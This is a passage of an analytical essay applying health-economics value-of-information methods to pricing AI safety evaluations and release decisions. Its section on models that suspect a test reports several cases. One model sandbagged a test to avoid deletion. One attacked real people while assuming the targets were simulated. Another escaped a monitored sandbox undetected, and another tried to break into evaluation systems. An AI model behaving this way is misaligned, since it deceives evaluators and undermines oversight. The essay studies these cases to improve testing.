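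If the control stops at least 46 of the 59 attempts, the updated estimate rises above 75% and the organisation can expand. Under the prior, there is a 29% chance of this, and expansion would then be worth about $1.26 million on average. The EVSI can be reconstructed from these two figures.

The EVPI is harder to defend as a ceiling, because its calculation assumes that an organisation with perfect information can break a policy that the organisation in the EVSI calculation has to follow. The $1,139,964 is the expected value of expanding in every case, including those in which the control stops fewer than 75% of attempts. The test has value only because of the policy. Without it, an organisation that cared only about expected value would expand whatever the test showed, because the $1.5 million gain would exceed the $1.2 million loss even if the control stopped nothing.

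If the policy applies in both calculations, perfect information is worth about $421,000. The 59 attempts provide 87% of that maximum instead of 32%, and even an unlimited number of further attempts would add less than $60,000. An organisation that relied on the published ceiling might pay for far more testing than it could use. Srivastava's full procedure for approving an expansion is stricter than this example, because it assumes a control has only the lowest success rate that the test results reasonably support. Under that procedure, fewer of the possible test results would permit expansion, and the 59 attempts would be worth less than $364,648.

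The live pilots in the table have the opposite weakness. Each has an EVSI of at least 96% of its EVPI, which would make it nearly as good as perfect information. The percentages are this high because the calculation counts only random sampling error. A real pilot may also involve unusually keen staff or easier cases, or may not predict what happens at five times the volume.

### Letting software decide when to collect data

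Two other papers from 2026 build the EVSI into software that repeatedly decides whether to collect more data. *HB-PVI* (2026) concerns a system that recognises what a person is doing and can be adapted to each user with labelled examples. At the main cost setting, the EVSI of one more label was exactly zero in all 470 decisions, covering 47 people and up to ten labels each, so the software collected no labels and kept the general model for everyone. With other costs and thresholds, the EVSI was positive in only 72 of 10,152 decisions.

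This could mean that personal labels have little value. But valuing labels one at a time can miss the value of several together, because one label may not be enough to change a choice that ten would change. A developer who valued an evaluation one test question at a time would have the same problem.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) simulates an organisation of people and AI agents that can audit 0, 1, 4 or 16 outputs at a time. Software calculates the EVSI of auditing each number of outputs and subtracts the cost. Across 6,912 runs, some of which used two simpler rules for comparison, the EVSI rule's results depended strongly on the prior. With no initial feedback, the software could stop collecting information altogether. A confident but wrong prior can make every audit look worthless, leaving the software without the information that would correct it.

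### Scoring questions by how much they would shift a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the term "value of information" for a different kind of measure. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it looked for the questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answer to each question. A question scored highly if they could expect to learn a lot about that outcome from its answer.

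In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and sees a 10% chance that, by 2030, an evaluation will find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If the evaluation finds this, the forecaster's estimate will rise to 4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 0.67%. The average shift is 0.6 percentage points. A question whose answer would move the estimate by only 0.1 points either way is much less informative.

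On the institute's measure, the average question that came from the interviews and would be settled by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it rests on judgements that eight people made before today's models were released.

A high forecasting score doesn't show that an evaluation is worth paying for. Suppose a government would restrict AI development only if it thought the risk of extinction was above 5%. Neither result of the invented evaluation would change its policy, so the evaluation would be worth nothing for that decision. If the government would act at 3%, the same evaluation could be worth a great deal. The score is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for the decision or the harm from getting it wrong. It can help researchers choose which evaluations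 to develop, but not how much to spend on them.

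## How could the harms and benefits of a release be put on one scale?

Health economists can put a monetary value on a trial because the cost-effectiveness threshold converts QALYs into pounds, so every outcome of the decision is measured in one unit. The dollar figures in the release example are not based on any such conversion rate. To repeat that calculation for a real model, a developer would need a comparable way to convert the harms and benefits of release into one unit.

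### The threshold as an exchange rate

NICE judges most treatments against a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For treatments in its highly specialised programme, which covers very rare diseases, it uses £100,000 per QALY. NICE admits that it lacks the information to calculate exactly how much health other patients lose when the NHS pays for something new, which is one reason it uses a range.

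The choice of rate has a large effect on the value of research. Suppose a new drug costs £3,000 more per patient than the old one and gives an expected 0.1 QALYs more. The cost is certain, but the health gain has a standard deviation of 0.05 QALYs. The formula used earlier then gives these values:

| Threshold per QALY | Mean net benefit of the new drug | Better choice | EVPI per patient | EVPI for 50,000 patients |
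|---|---|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | −£1,700 | Old drug | £1 | £0.05m |
| £20,000 | −£1,000 | Old drug | £83 | £4.2m |
| £25,000 | −£500 | Old drug | £288 | £14.4m |
| £30,000 | £0 | Either | £598 | £29.9m |
| £35,000 | £500 | New drug | £476 | £23.8m |

The EVPI is largest at £30,000, where the two drugs look equally good. Above that threshold it falls because the new drug becomes the clearer choice, even though a higher threshold makes a mistake about the health gain more expensive. If the drug cost only £2,000 more, the EVPI would fall across NICE's range, from £288 per patient at £25,000 to £190 at £35,000.

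The £13,000 in the top row is an estimate of what the NHS spends to produce one more QALY. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cite it in arguing against the recent increase in NICE's threshold range, which was previously £20,000–£30,000. They attribute the increase to pressure from drug companies and from the US government in trade talks, and point out that no new evidence on NHS spending supported it. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

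Vallejo-Torres and colleagues conclude that value of information "cannot be coherently estimated using arbitrary thresholds". In the table, a £2 million trial of this drug could be worthwhile at £25,000 per QALY, but at £13,000 even perfect information is worth only about £45,000. The two sides of this dispute agree on what the threshold should measure, and their figures differ by a factor of less than three. AI developers, by contrast, have no fixed budget like the NHS's from which to derive a rate, and much of the harm from a release would fall on people who are not their customers.

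### What governments pay to prevent a death

One candidate is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies use about that figure or more. An analyst could estimate the harm from a release in dollars by multiplying this value by the expected number of deaths and adding the economic damage.

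California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, implies a similar rate. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally bad, each person killed or seriously injured counts as much as $20 million of damage.

NICE's rate gives a much lower figure. A person with 40 healthy years left would lose 40 QALYs by dying now, worth £1.4 million at £35,000 each. The figures differ because the value of a statistical life measures how much money people would give up to reduce their risk of dying, while NICE's threshold is supposed to measure what a limited budget could buy instead. The value of a statistical life fits a release decision better, because restricting a model does not take money from hospitals. A government agency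 with a fixed budget for evaluations would be closer to NICE's position, and would need to know what its other projects could achieve.

### Models of harm from misuse

A value per death is of little use without an estimate of how many deaths or how much damage a model would cause. The most detailed attempts concern cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a project of the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They estimated these numbers first for attackers without AI, then for attackers with a model that can solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

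For ransomware attacks on small firms, their starting figures are ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with about a 10% chance of success per attempt, which gives 200 successful attacks a year. Suppose, to continue with invented figures, that each successful attack costs its victims $500,000, for a total of $100m a year. If an AI model raised the number of groups to 15 and the chance of success to 15%, there would be 450 successful attacks and $225m of damage a year. The extra $125m a year is the kind of figure to use in the release calculation.

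The real inputs are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues put the number of groups at 1 to 40. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on this scenario, but for the other eight scenarios the project relied on language models playing the part of experts. Where both made estimates, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the models'. The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

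SaferAI's plain-language account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, adds that the human estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000. That is little money compared with the sums in the release example. The models hold defences constant as AI improves, and SaferAI had not yet checked them against real incidents. A commenter on the account suspected that asking experts directly for the total damage would work better, partly because the number of attacks could rise sharply once a type of attack became easy.

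Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They studied worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, and considered only those that destroy or lock data. They estimated that two such worms in 2017 caused about $1bn of damage (WannaCry) and $10bn (NotPetya). They asked how much the danger would grow if freely downloadable AI without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write the powerful attack code that such a worm needs.

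Halstead and Righetti's risk model multiplies the attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage, and gives an increase of roughly $1bn to $10bn a year. The direct survey gave larger increases. The median expert expected annual damage to rise from $15bn to $67bn, and the median superforecaster from $10bn to $33bn. Halstead and Righetti find the survey's starting figures implausible, because past attacks suggest about $1bn a year, and they give more weight to their other methods. The survey was small, with 17 to 21 people in each round, and took place before AI systems became much better at writing attack code in 2026.

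Even the narrower range of $1bn to $10bn is too wide to settle the release example, because the basic test is worth $25.6m at $1bn and nothing at $10bn.

A developer also can't use either figure directly, because the release calculation should use the harm that one release adds, while GovAI's estimates describe a world in which the capability is widely available. If a rival were about to publish an equally capable model, this release would only bring the damage forward by a few months. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting capability limits should count about 6 to 12 months of expected costs. That period corresponds to the number of years a health decision stands.

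A developer also can't avoid the problem by expressing harm as a percentage increase in crime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* found existing estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, so a 10% increase could add a few billion dollars in damage or a few trillion.

SaferAI's method can also give the chance that annual damage will exceed a stated sum. A regulator could compare that chance with a legal limit, but a VOI calculation requires the average loss, which the chance alone doesn't determine. For example, a 1% chance of losing more than $1bn adds about $10m to the expected annual loss if the damage would be just over $1bn, but adds $1bn if the damage would be $100bn.

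### What it is worth to avoid a catastrophe

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At $10m per life, a person should be willing to give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of American output per head. To find how much a country should spend, Jones derives this condition:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, and δ (delta) is the risk that remains. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Their product is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of its income.

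In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's income would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade, or 8.3% if a life is worth $5m instead of $10m. Most combinations of inputs that Jones tries justify spending at least 1% of income, although spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

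These results leave out the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify far more government spending to reduce catastrophic risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) measures the benefits of AI-driven growth and the risk of extinction on a single scale of human welfare. It finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic AI experts believe.

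Such studies support a large total budget for safety, but they don't show what one evaluation is worth. Jones's answer depends on how far spending reduces the risk, a number he has to assume. An evaluation's value depends on how much risk the release being tested adds and whether the test could reveal it.

The result is also extremely sensitive to small probabilities when the possible harm is this large. At $10m each, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. Suppose releasing the dangerous model in the original example also carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. That would add $3.4bn to the expected harm of $1bn and cut the value of the basic test from $25.6m to $8.6m. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $35bn and neither test would be worth anything for the choice between release and restriction. No evaluation can distinguish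 those two probabilities, so the result would depend on the analyst's guess.

### What an insurer would charge

Insurers put prices on rare disasters, and some estimates of AI harm already use their scenarios. Halstead and Righetti take their upper limit of about $150bn for a worm attack from the Lloyd's insurance market. Lloyd's adds up the clean-up costs, ransoms and lost revenue of infected firms, then multiplies the lost revenue to allow for losses at the firms that trade with them. The result is about $2,600 per infected computer, less than the $4,000 to $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti calculate for the 2017 worms.

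An insurance premium would be useful evidence of harm because an insurer that set it too low would lose money, whereas a scenario is only an estimate of damage. But a premium combines the probability of a loss with its size. In the original release example, a fair premium for all the harm would be about $50m plus the insurer's costs and profit. An analyst who entered that sum as the harm from a dangerous model would count the 5% probability twice.

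Policies also have limits and exclusions, and they cover only losses for which someone has a valid claim. If a developer has $100m of liability cover, its premium does not reflect any damage above that amount.

### The cost of holding back a useful model

Benefits, like harms, need to be converted into dollars. The $40m cost of restriction in the release example could represent two million people who go without the model for a year, if each would have gained $20 from it. That gain should be measured against the next-best model they could use. If a rival's product is nearly as good, users lose little, even if the developer loses a lot of revenue. The $40m could also represent four deaths, valued at $10m each, that the model would have prevented, for instance by speeding up medical research.

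The effect of changing this one figure, with the harm fixed at $1bn and the chance of danger at 5%, is as follows.

| Benefit lost through restriction | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI, basic | EVSI, rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | Restrict | $3.8m | $0 | $0.9m |
| $40m | Restrict | $38.0m | $25.6m | $31.8m |
| $100m | Release | $45.0m | $21.5m | $33.3m |
| $400m | Release | $30.0m | $0 | $0 |

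An analyst who leaves out most of the benefits, perhaps because they are spread thinly over many users, will conclude that the developer should restrict the model without paying for the basic test. Exaggerating the benefits also makes both tests look worthless, because the developer would release the model even after a flag. Even careful estimates of harm therefore can't show whether a test is worth running if the benefits are a guess.

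Restrictions can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Halstead and Righetti point out that safeguards against hacking make a model less useful to the people who find and fix security flaws. One policy they consider gives selected defenders four months with the unrestricted model before anyone can download it. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

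Some economists count benefits on a much larger scale. Jones describes an earlier paper in which he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. The acceptable risk was fairly large if AI also helps people live longer, because the benefit is then measured in lives as well as money. However, "The AI Dilemma", a forum post that extends the model, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if society can pause to work on safety. A pause delays the benefits without giving them up, just as waiting did in Palmer and Smith's investment example. For the same reason, restricting one model for a few months loses only a tiny part of the total benefit of AI. The direct costs of testing and delay need to be estimated separately.

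### Whose losses count

NICE counts health effects and NHS costs because it acts for the health service, whereas an AI developer counts only what affects the company, unless the law or its own principles require more. In the release example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm had no financial reason to test.

Suppose the developer expects to bear $400m of the $1bn and all of the $40m cost of restriction. It must choose between the $2m basic test and the $7m rigorous test.

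| | Regulator counting $1bn of harm | Developer counting $400m |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without a test | Restrict | Release |
| EVSI, basic test | $25.6m | $8.6m |
| EVSI, rigorous test | $31.8m | $13.3m |
| ENBS, basic test | $23.6m | $6.6m |
| ENBS, rigorous test | $24.8m | $6.3m |

The developer tests the model and acts on the result exactly as the regulator would. But it buys the basic test, because the extra rigour of the better test costs $5m and is worth $4.7m to the developer, although it is worth $6.2m to the public. An outsider who saw only that the developer had run an evaluation and restricted every model that failed would not notice anything wrong.

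Here the two-stage plan, which runs the rigorous test only on models that fail the basic one, would remove the disagreement because it has the highest expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) for both parties.

A developer can underinvest in testing even if it weighs harms against benefits fairly. If it bore 40% of both the harm and the cost of restriction, it would make the same release decisions as the regulator. But the extra rigour would be worth only $2.5m to it, and it would pay the full $5m. A public subsidy or a legal requirement could lead it to run the better test.

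Making developers liable for more of the damage would bring their calculations closer to the public's. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, on the economic effects of AI-powered cyberattacks, calls on the US government to clarify the law on AI liability. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability has the least effect on the largest losses unless insurers or the state cover the rest.

A national regulator may also leave out harm to people in other countries. Halstead and Righetti note that NotPetya's creators designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. If $600m of the $1bn in harm fell on foreigners and a regulator ignored that part, it would count only $400m and choose the basic test for the same reason as the developer.

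## How much does an evaluation result reveal about real-world risk?

The $25.6m value of the basic test in the release example depends on three assumed numbers: a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. A developer with a real model would have to estimate these numbers, even if everyone agreed on how to price the harms and benefits.

The 5% is the prior. Sensitivity and specificity make up the likelihood, which is the chance of each test result in each true state of the world. An EVSI calculation needs both, because together they determine how often each result will occur and what the decision-maker should believe after seeing it. After a clean result, for example:

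P(dangerous | clean) = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

Here p is the prior. With the assumed numbers, the answer is 0.005/0.765, or 0.65%.

### Where a clinical trial gets these numbers

In medicine, the prior usually comes from earlier studies. The four trials behind the antibiotics analysis were poor, but they measured infections in children.

The likelihood comes from the design of the new trial. Researchers measure health and costs in patients like those the health system will treat. If they recruit and randomize properly, their result differs from the truth mainly by chance, and an analyst can use statistical theory to calculate the likely size of the difference before anyone enrols. In the treatment example, a trial with 200 patients per arm has a standard error of £1,000, so its result will be within £1,000 of the truth about two-thirds of the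 time.

Real trials fall short of this ideal when volunteers are healthier than ordinary patients or when the study ends too soon. An AI evaluation falls much further short, because it records a model's answers or what volunteers achieve with the model's help, whereas the harm that matters happens after release and involves people who took no part in the test.

To measure a test's sensitivity to real harm, a developer would need a set of models that it already knew to be dangerous. Severe harms are rare, so that set would be small. If the test flagged nine of ten such models, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 56% to almost 100%. In the release example, the basic test could then be worth anywhere from $9m to $30m. Specificity is also hard to check, because a developer restricts the models that a test flags and so nobody learns which of them would have been harmless.

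### Trusting an overrated test

Suppose the developer believes that the basic test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and acts on every result, but the true sensitivity is lower.

| True sensitivity | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Cost of restricting flagged models | Harm from cleared models | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65% | $9.4m | $5.0m | $25.6m |
| 0.60 | 2.6% | $8.8m | $20.0m | $11.2m |
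| 0.30 | 4.4% | $8.2m | $35.0m | −$3.2m |

At a sensitivity of 0.60, the test misses four dangerous models in ten instead of one, and its value falls to $11.2m. At 0.30, the developer would do better to restrict every model without testing, because releasing a cleared model costs $44m on average, $4m more than restricting it. The two options cost the same at a sensitivity of about 0.37.

In theory, EVSI is never negative, because a decision-maker who sees a result can always ignore it. A developer that knew the sensitivity was 0.30 would restrict even the models that the test cleared, and the test would be worth nothing instead of minus $3.2m. But this guarantee holds only under the probabilities that the developer assumes. If it assumes a sensitivity of 0.90, it will calculate an EVSI of $25.6m whatever the true sensitivity is.

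The developer probably wouldn't notice the mistake from the results. It expects the test to flag 23.5% of models like this one, and if the true sensitivity is 0.30, the test would flag 20.5%. Over 100 models, that is a difference of three flags, which could easily be chance. Most flags come from safe models in either case.

A developer that doesn't know a test's sensitivity can still calculate an EVSI, because only the average sensitivity matters for one test and one decision. If sensitivities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 are equally likely, the test is worth $11.2m, the same as if the sensitivity were known to be 0.60. Learning the true figure would let the developer ignore the test when it is too weak, which would raise the average value to $12.3m. Research on the test's sensitivity is therefore worth up to $1.1m for each release decision that relies on the test.

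Overrating a test can also hurt a developer that would otherwise release the model. If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 1%, trusting a test with a true sensitivity of 0.60 is $2.2m worse than not testing, because the test catches too few dangerous models to make up for its false alarms.

### A trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial with human participants measures something closer to real harm than a test of the model alone does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the models' safety filters off, and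 76 to use the internet alone.

The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a relatively safe virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

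Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

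So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, which roughly triples the odds. At the completion rate observed in the internet group, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required roughly 310 people per group. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

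These percentages are sensitivities. Suppose that a dangerous model doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks and a safe model has no effect. A developer that treated a significant result as a flag would have a test with sensitivity 0.36 and specificity of about 0.95. A non-significant result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.4%. Claxton's objection to significance as a decision rule applies here too, because the developer would be discarding information in the counts. The actual counts, four against five, lower the probability to about 2.2%. If a dangerous model instead triples the odds, the same counts lower it to 0.9%.

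All of this concerns success in a laboratory, and estimating expected harm from it requires further assumptions that the trial could not test. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately instead of as one project. They were also paid volunteers with four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

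Computer-based tests can give very different results from laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. If real harm requires success in a laboratory, an evaluation built from such tasks could flag many models that give novices little practical help. Its specificity would then be lower for harm than for biological knowledge.

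The trial is also a weak basis for a prior about newer models. One explanation for the result was that text can't convey hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models also often gave wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use. The 2026 models they tested were more accurate, so wrong advice is becoming less of an obstacle.

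### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it. People in a clinical trial also know that they are in one, and may take better care of themselves as a result. But this usually happens in both arms, so much of the effect cancels out, and measuring a tumour doesn't change how it grows.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

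The 96% is not an error rate, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's own tests of the same model, gives the more relevant figure. In 43% of test conversations, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

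The likelihood has to include that effect. Suppose the basic test would catch 90% of dangerous models if they behaved normally. If a third of dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, its sensitivity falls to 0.60, and if two-thirds do, it falls to 0.30. The two lower rows of the table show these cases, where the test is worth $11.2m and minus $3.2m respectively.

Models have hidden their abilities in experiments. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the right answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Evaluators also can't rely on a model to reveal that it suspects it is being tested. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

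Evaluators may also be tempted to dismiss bad behavior when a model thinks it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. An evaluator who discounts all such behavior will have fewer false alarms but will also miss real dangers.

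Refusals complicate the likelihood further. AISI asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched its actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that the model refused in 64% of runs and escaped undetected in 45% of the rest, which is about 16% of all runs. Which figure a developer should use depends on whether the model would also refuse outside a test.

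### Tests that stop too soon

A test can also miss a capability because the evaluators stop it too early. AI systems use tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, as they work through a long task, and evaluators usually cap the number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares results under different caps. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of solving cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of solving tasks that take about 14 hours.

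Suppose a developer flags any model that can do hacking work that would take a skilled person 8 hours. The same model could go unflagged when tested with a small token budget and be flagged with a larger one. In one AISI exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. When deciding whether to release a model, the developer should therefore estimate the test's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a dangerous model, based on what an attacker could afford to spend after release. An attacker may spend much more than the evaluator did.

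The problem is worse for newer models, which gain more from extra tokens. If a relative capability assessment gives a new model and an older, safe one the same small budget, it can therefore understate the difference in their capabilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results across a range of budgets, and cautions that when extra tokens bring no improvement, the cause may be the test's setup rather than a limit of the model. Sometimes the limit is real, though. On a set of healthcare questions, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget.

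The number of attempts also affects how much a result reveals about risk. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts on average, a test of 50 attempts has a 61% chance of showing no successes, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software for deciding when to end a test. To avoid missing such rare successes, the software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

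An evaluation can overstate a capability too. A model may pass without doing the task, which would lower the test's specificity. AISI describes a cybersecurity test with a faulty setup that made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If a model passed a test this way, a simple score would be counted as evidence of a skill the model hadn't shown, although the cheating would be worrying in itself. If such errors reduced the basic test's specificity from 0.80 to 0.60, the test's value would fall from $25.6m to $18.0m.

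### Asking experts

Analysts can ask experts to estimate a number that nobody has measured. The novice trial offers a rare chance to check such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

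| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual completion rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. This is one trial, so it doesn't show that experts always overestimate the danger. Parry and colleagues note that forecasters' short-term predictions have tended to underestimate AI's benchmark scores.

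The forecasters also disagreed widely about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Disagreement this wide about a prior can leave the value of a test almost completely uncertain. In the release example, the basic test is worth nothing if the chance of danger is below about 0.9% or above 25%, and it is worth most, $26.9m, at 4%. If experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, also a 200-fold range, the test could be worth anything from zero to $26.9m.

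Experts can also estimate how a test result changes the risk of harm. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 5% of the other group, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If each outbreak caused $1 trillion of damage, that increase would add $4bn to the expected harm in 2028, enough to matter in a release decision. The trial's results could be used to check the forecasts of laboratory success, but not this estimate of outbreak risk.

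After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of the outbreak risk moved closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial shifted their beliefs, but closer agreement doesn't make the new figure accurate. Expert estimates are more useful for finding out which priors would change the decision than for supplying a single number for the calculation.

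### Following models after release

Hospitals can follow patients for years to find out whether a treatment worked. A developer could likewise track the harm its models cause after release and use the record to correct its priors and likelihoods. This is difficult even for self-driving cars, whose crashes are far easier to observe than an attacker's use of a chatbot.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that American regulators collect from operators of driverless cars. A count of crashes doesn't measure risk, because a company that drives more miles will have more crashes. Companies also drive in different places and have different access to information about crashes. Researchers who studied 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips divided crashes by miles, which helps, but they still needed a fair comparison with human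 drivers on similar roads.

Rare outcomes are the hardest to measure. Lin and colleagues estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. If fatal crashes happen once every 100 million miles, a system must drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

A year without an attack after an AI release reveals even less. Suppose the $1bn of expected harm from a dangerous model comes from a 10% chance of one $10bn attack in the first year. If the year passes without an attack, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 5% to 4.5%. Follow-up is much more informative when harms are smaller and more frequent. If the same $1bn would come from 2,000 frauds of $500,000 each, the absence of such frauds would be strong evidence that the model was safe, provided investigators could tell which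 frauds had involved the model and which would have happened without it.

The developer owns most of the records that investigators would need for this. Lin and colleagues see the same tension with self-driving cars, where the operator has the best data but also a stake in the conclusion. They ask for openness about definitions and assumptions, and for independent replication where possible.

Follow-up that begins at release can also start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some recent incidents arose so early in development that tests of the finished model could not have caught them. Even a perfect test just before release has no value for harm of that kind. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees during development.

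## What does more testing cost, and how long do its results stay useful?

In the release example, the basic test costs $2m, the rigorous one costs $7m, and each informs a single decision. These assumptions affect the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). In health, a study's value grows with the number of future patients. An AI evaluation's value depends on how long the results, and the test itself, stay useful.

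### Computing

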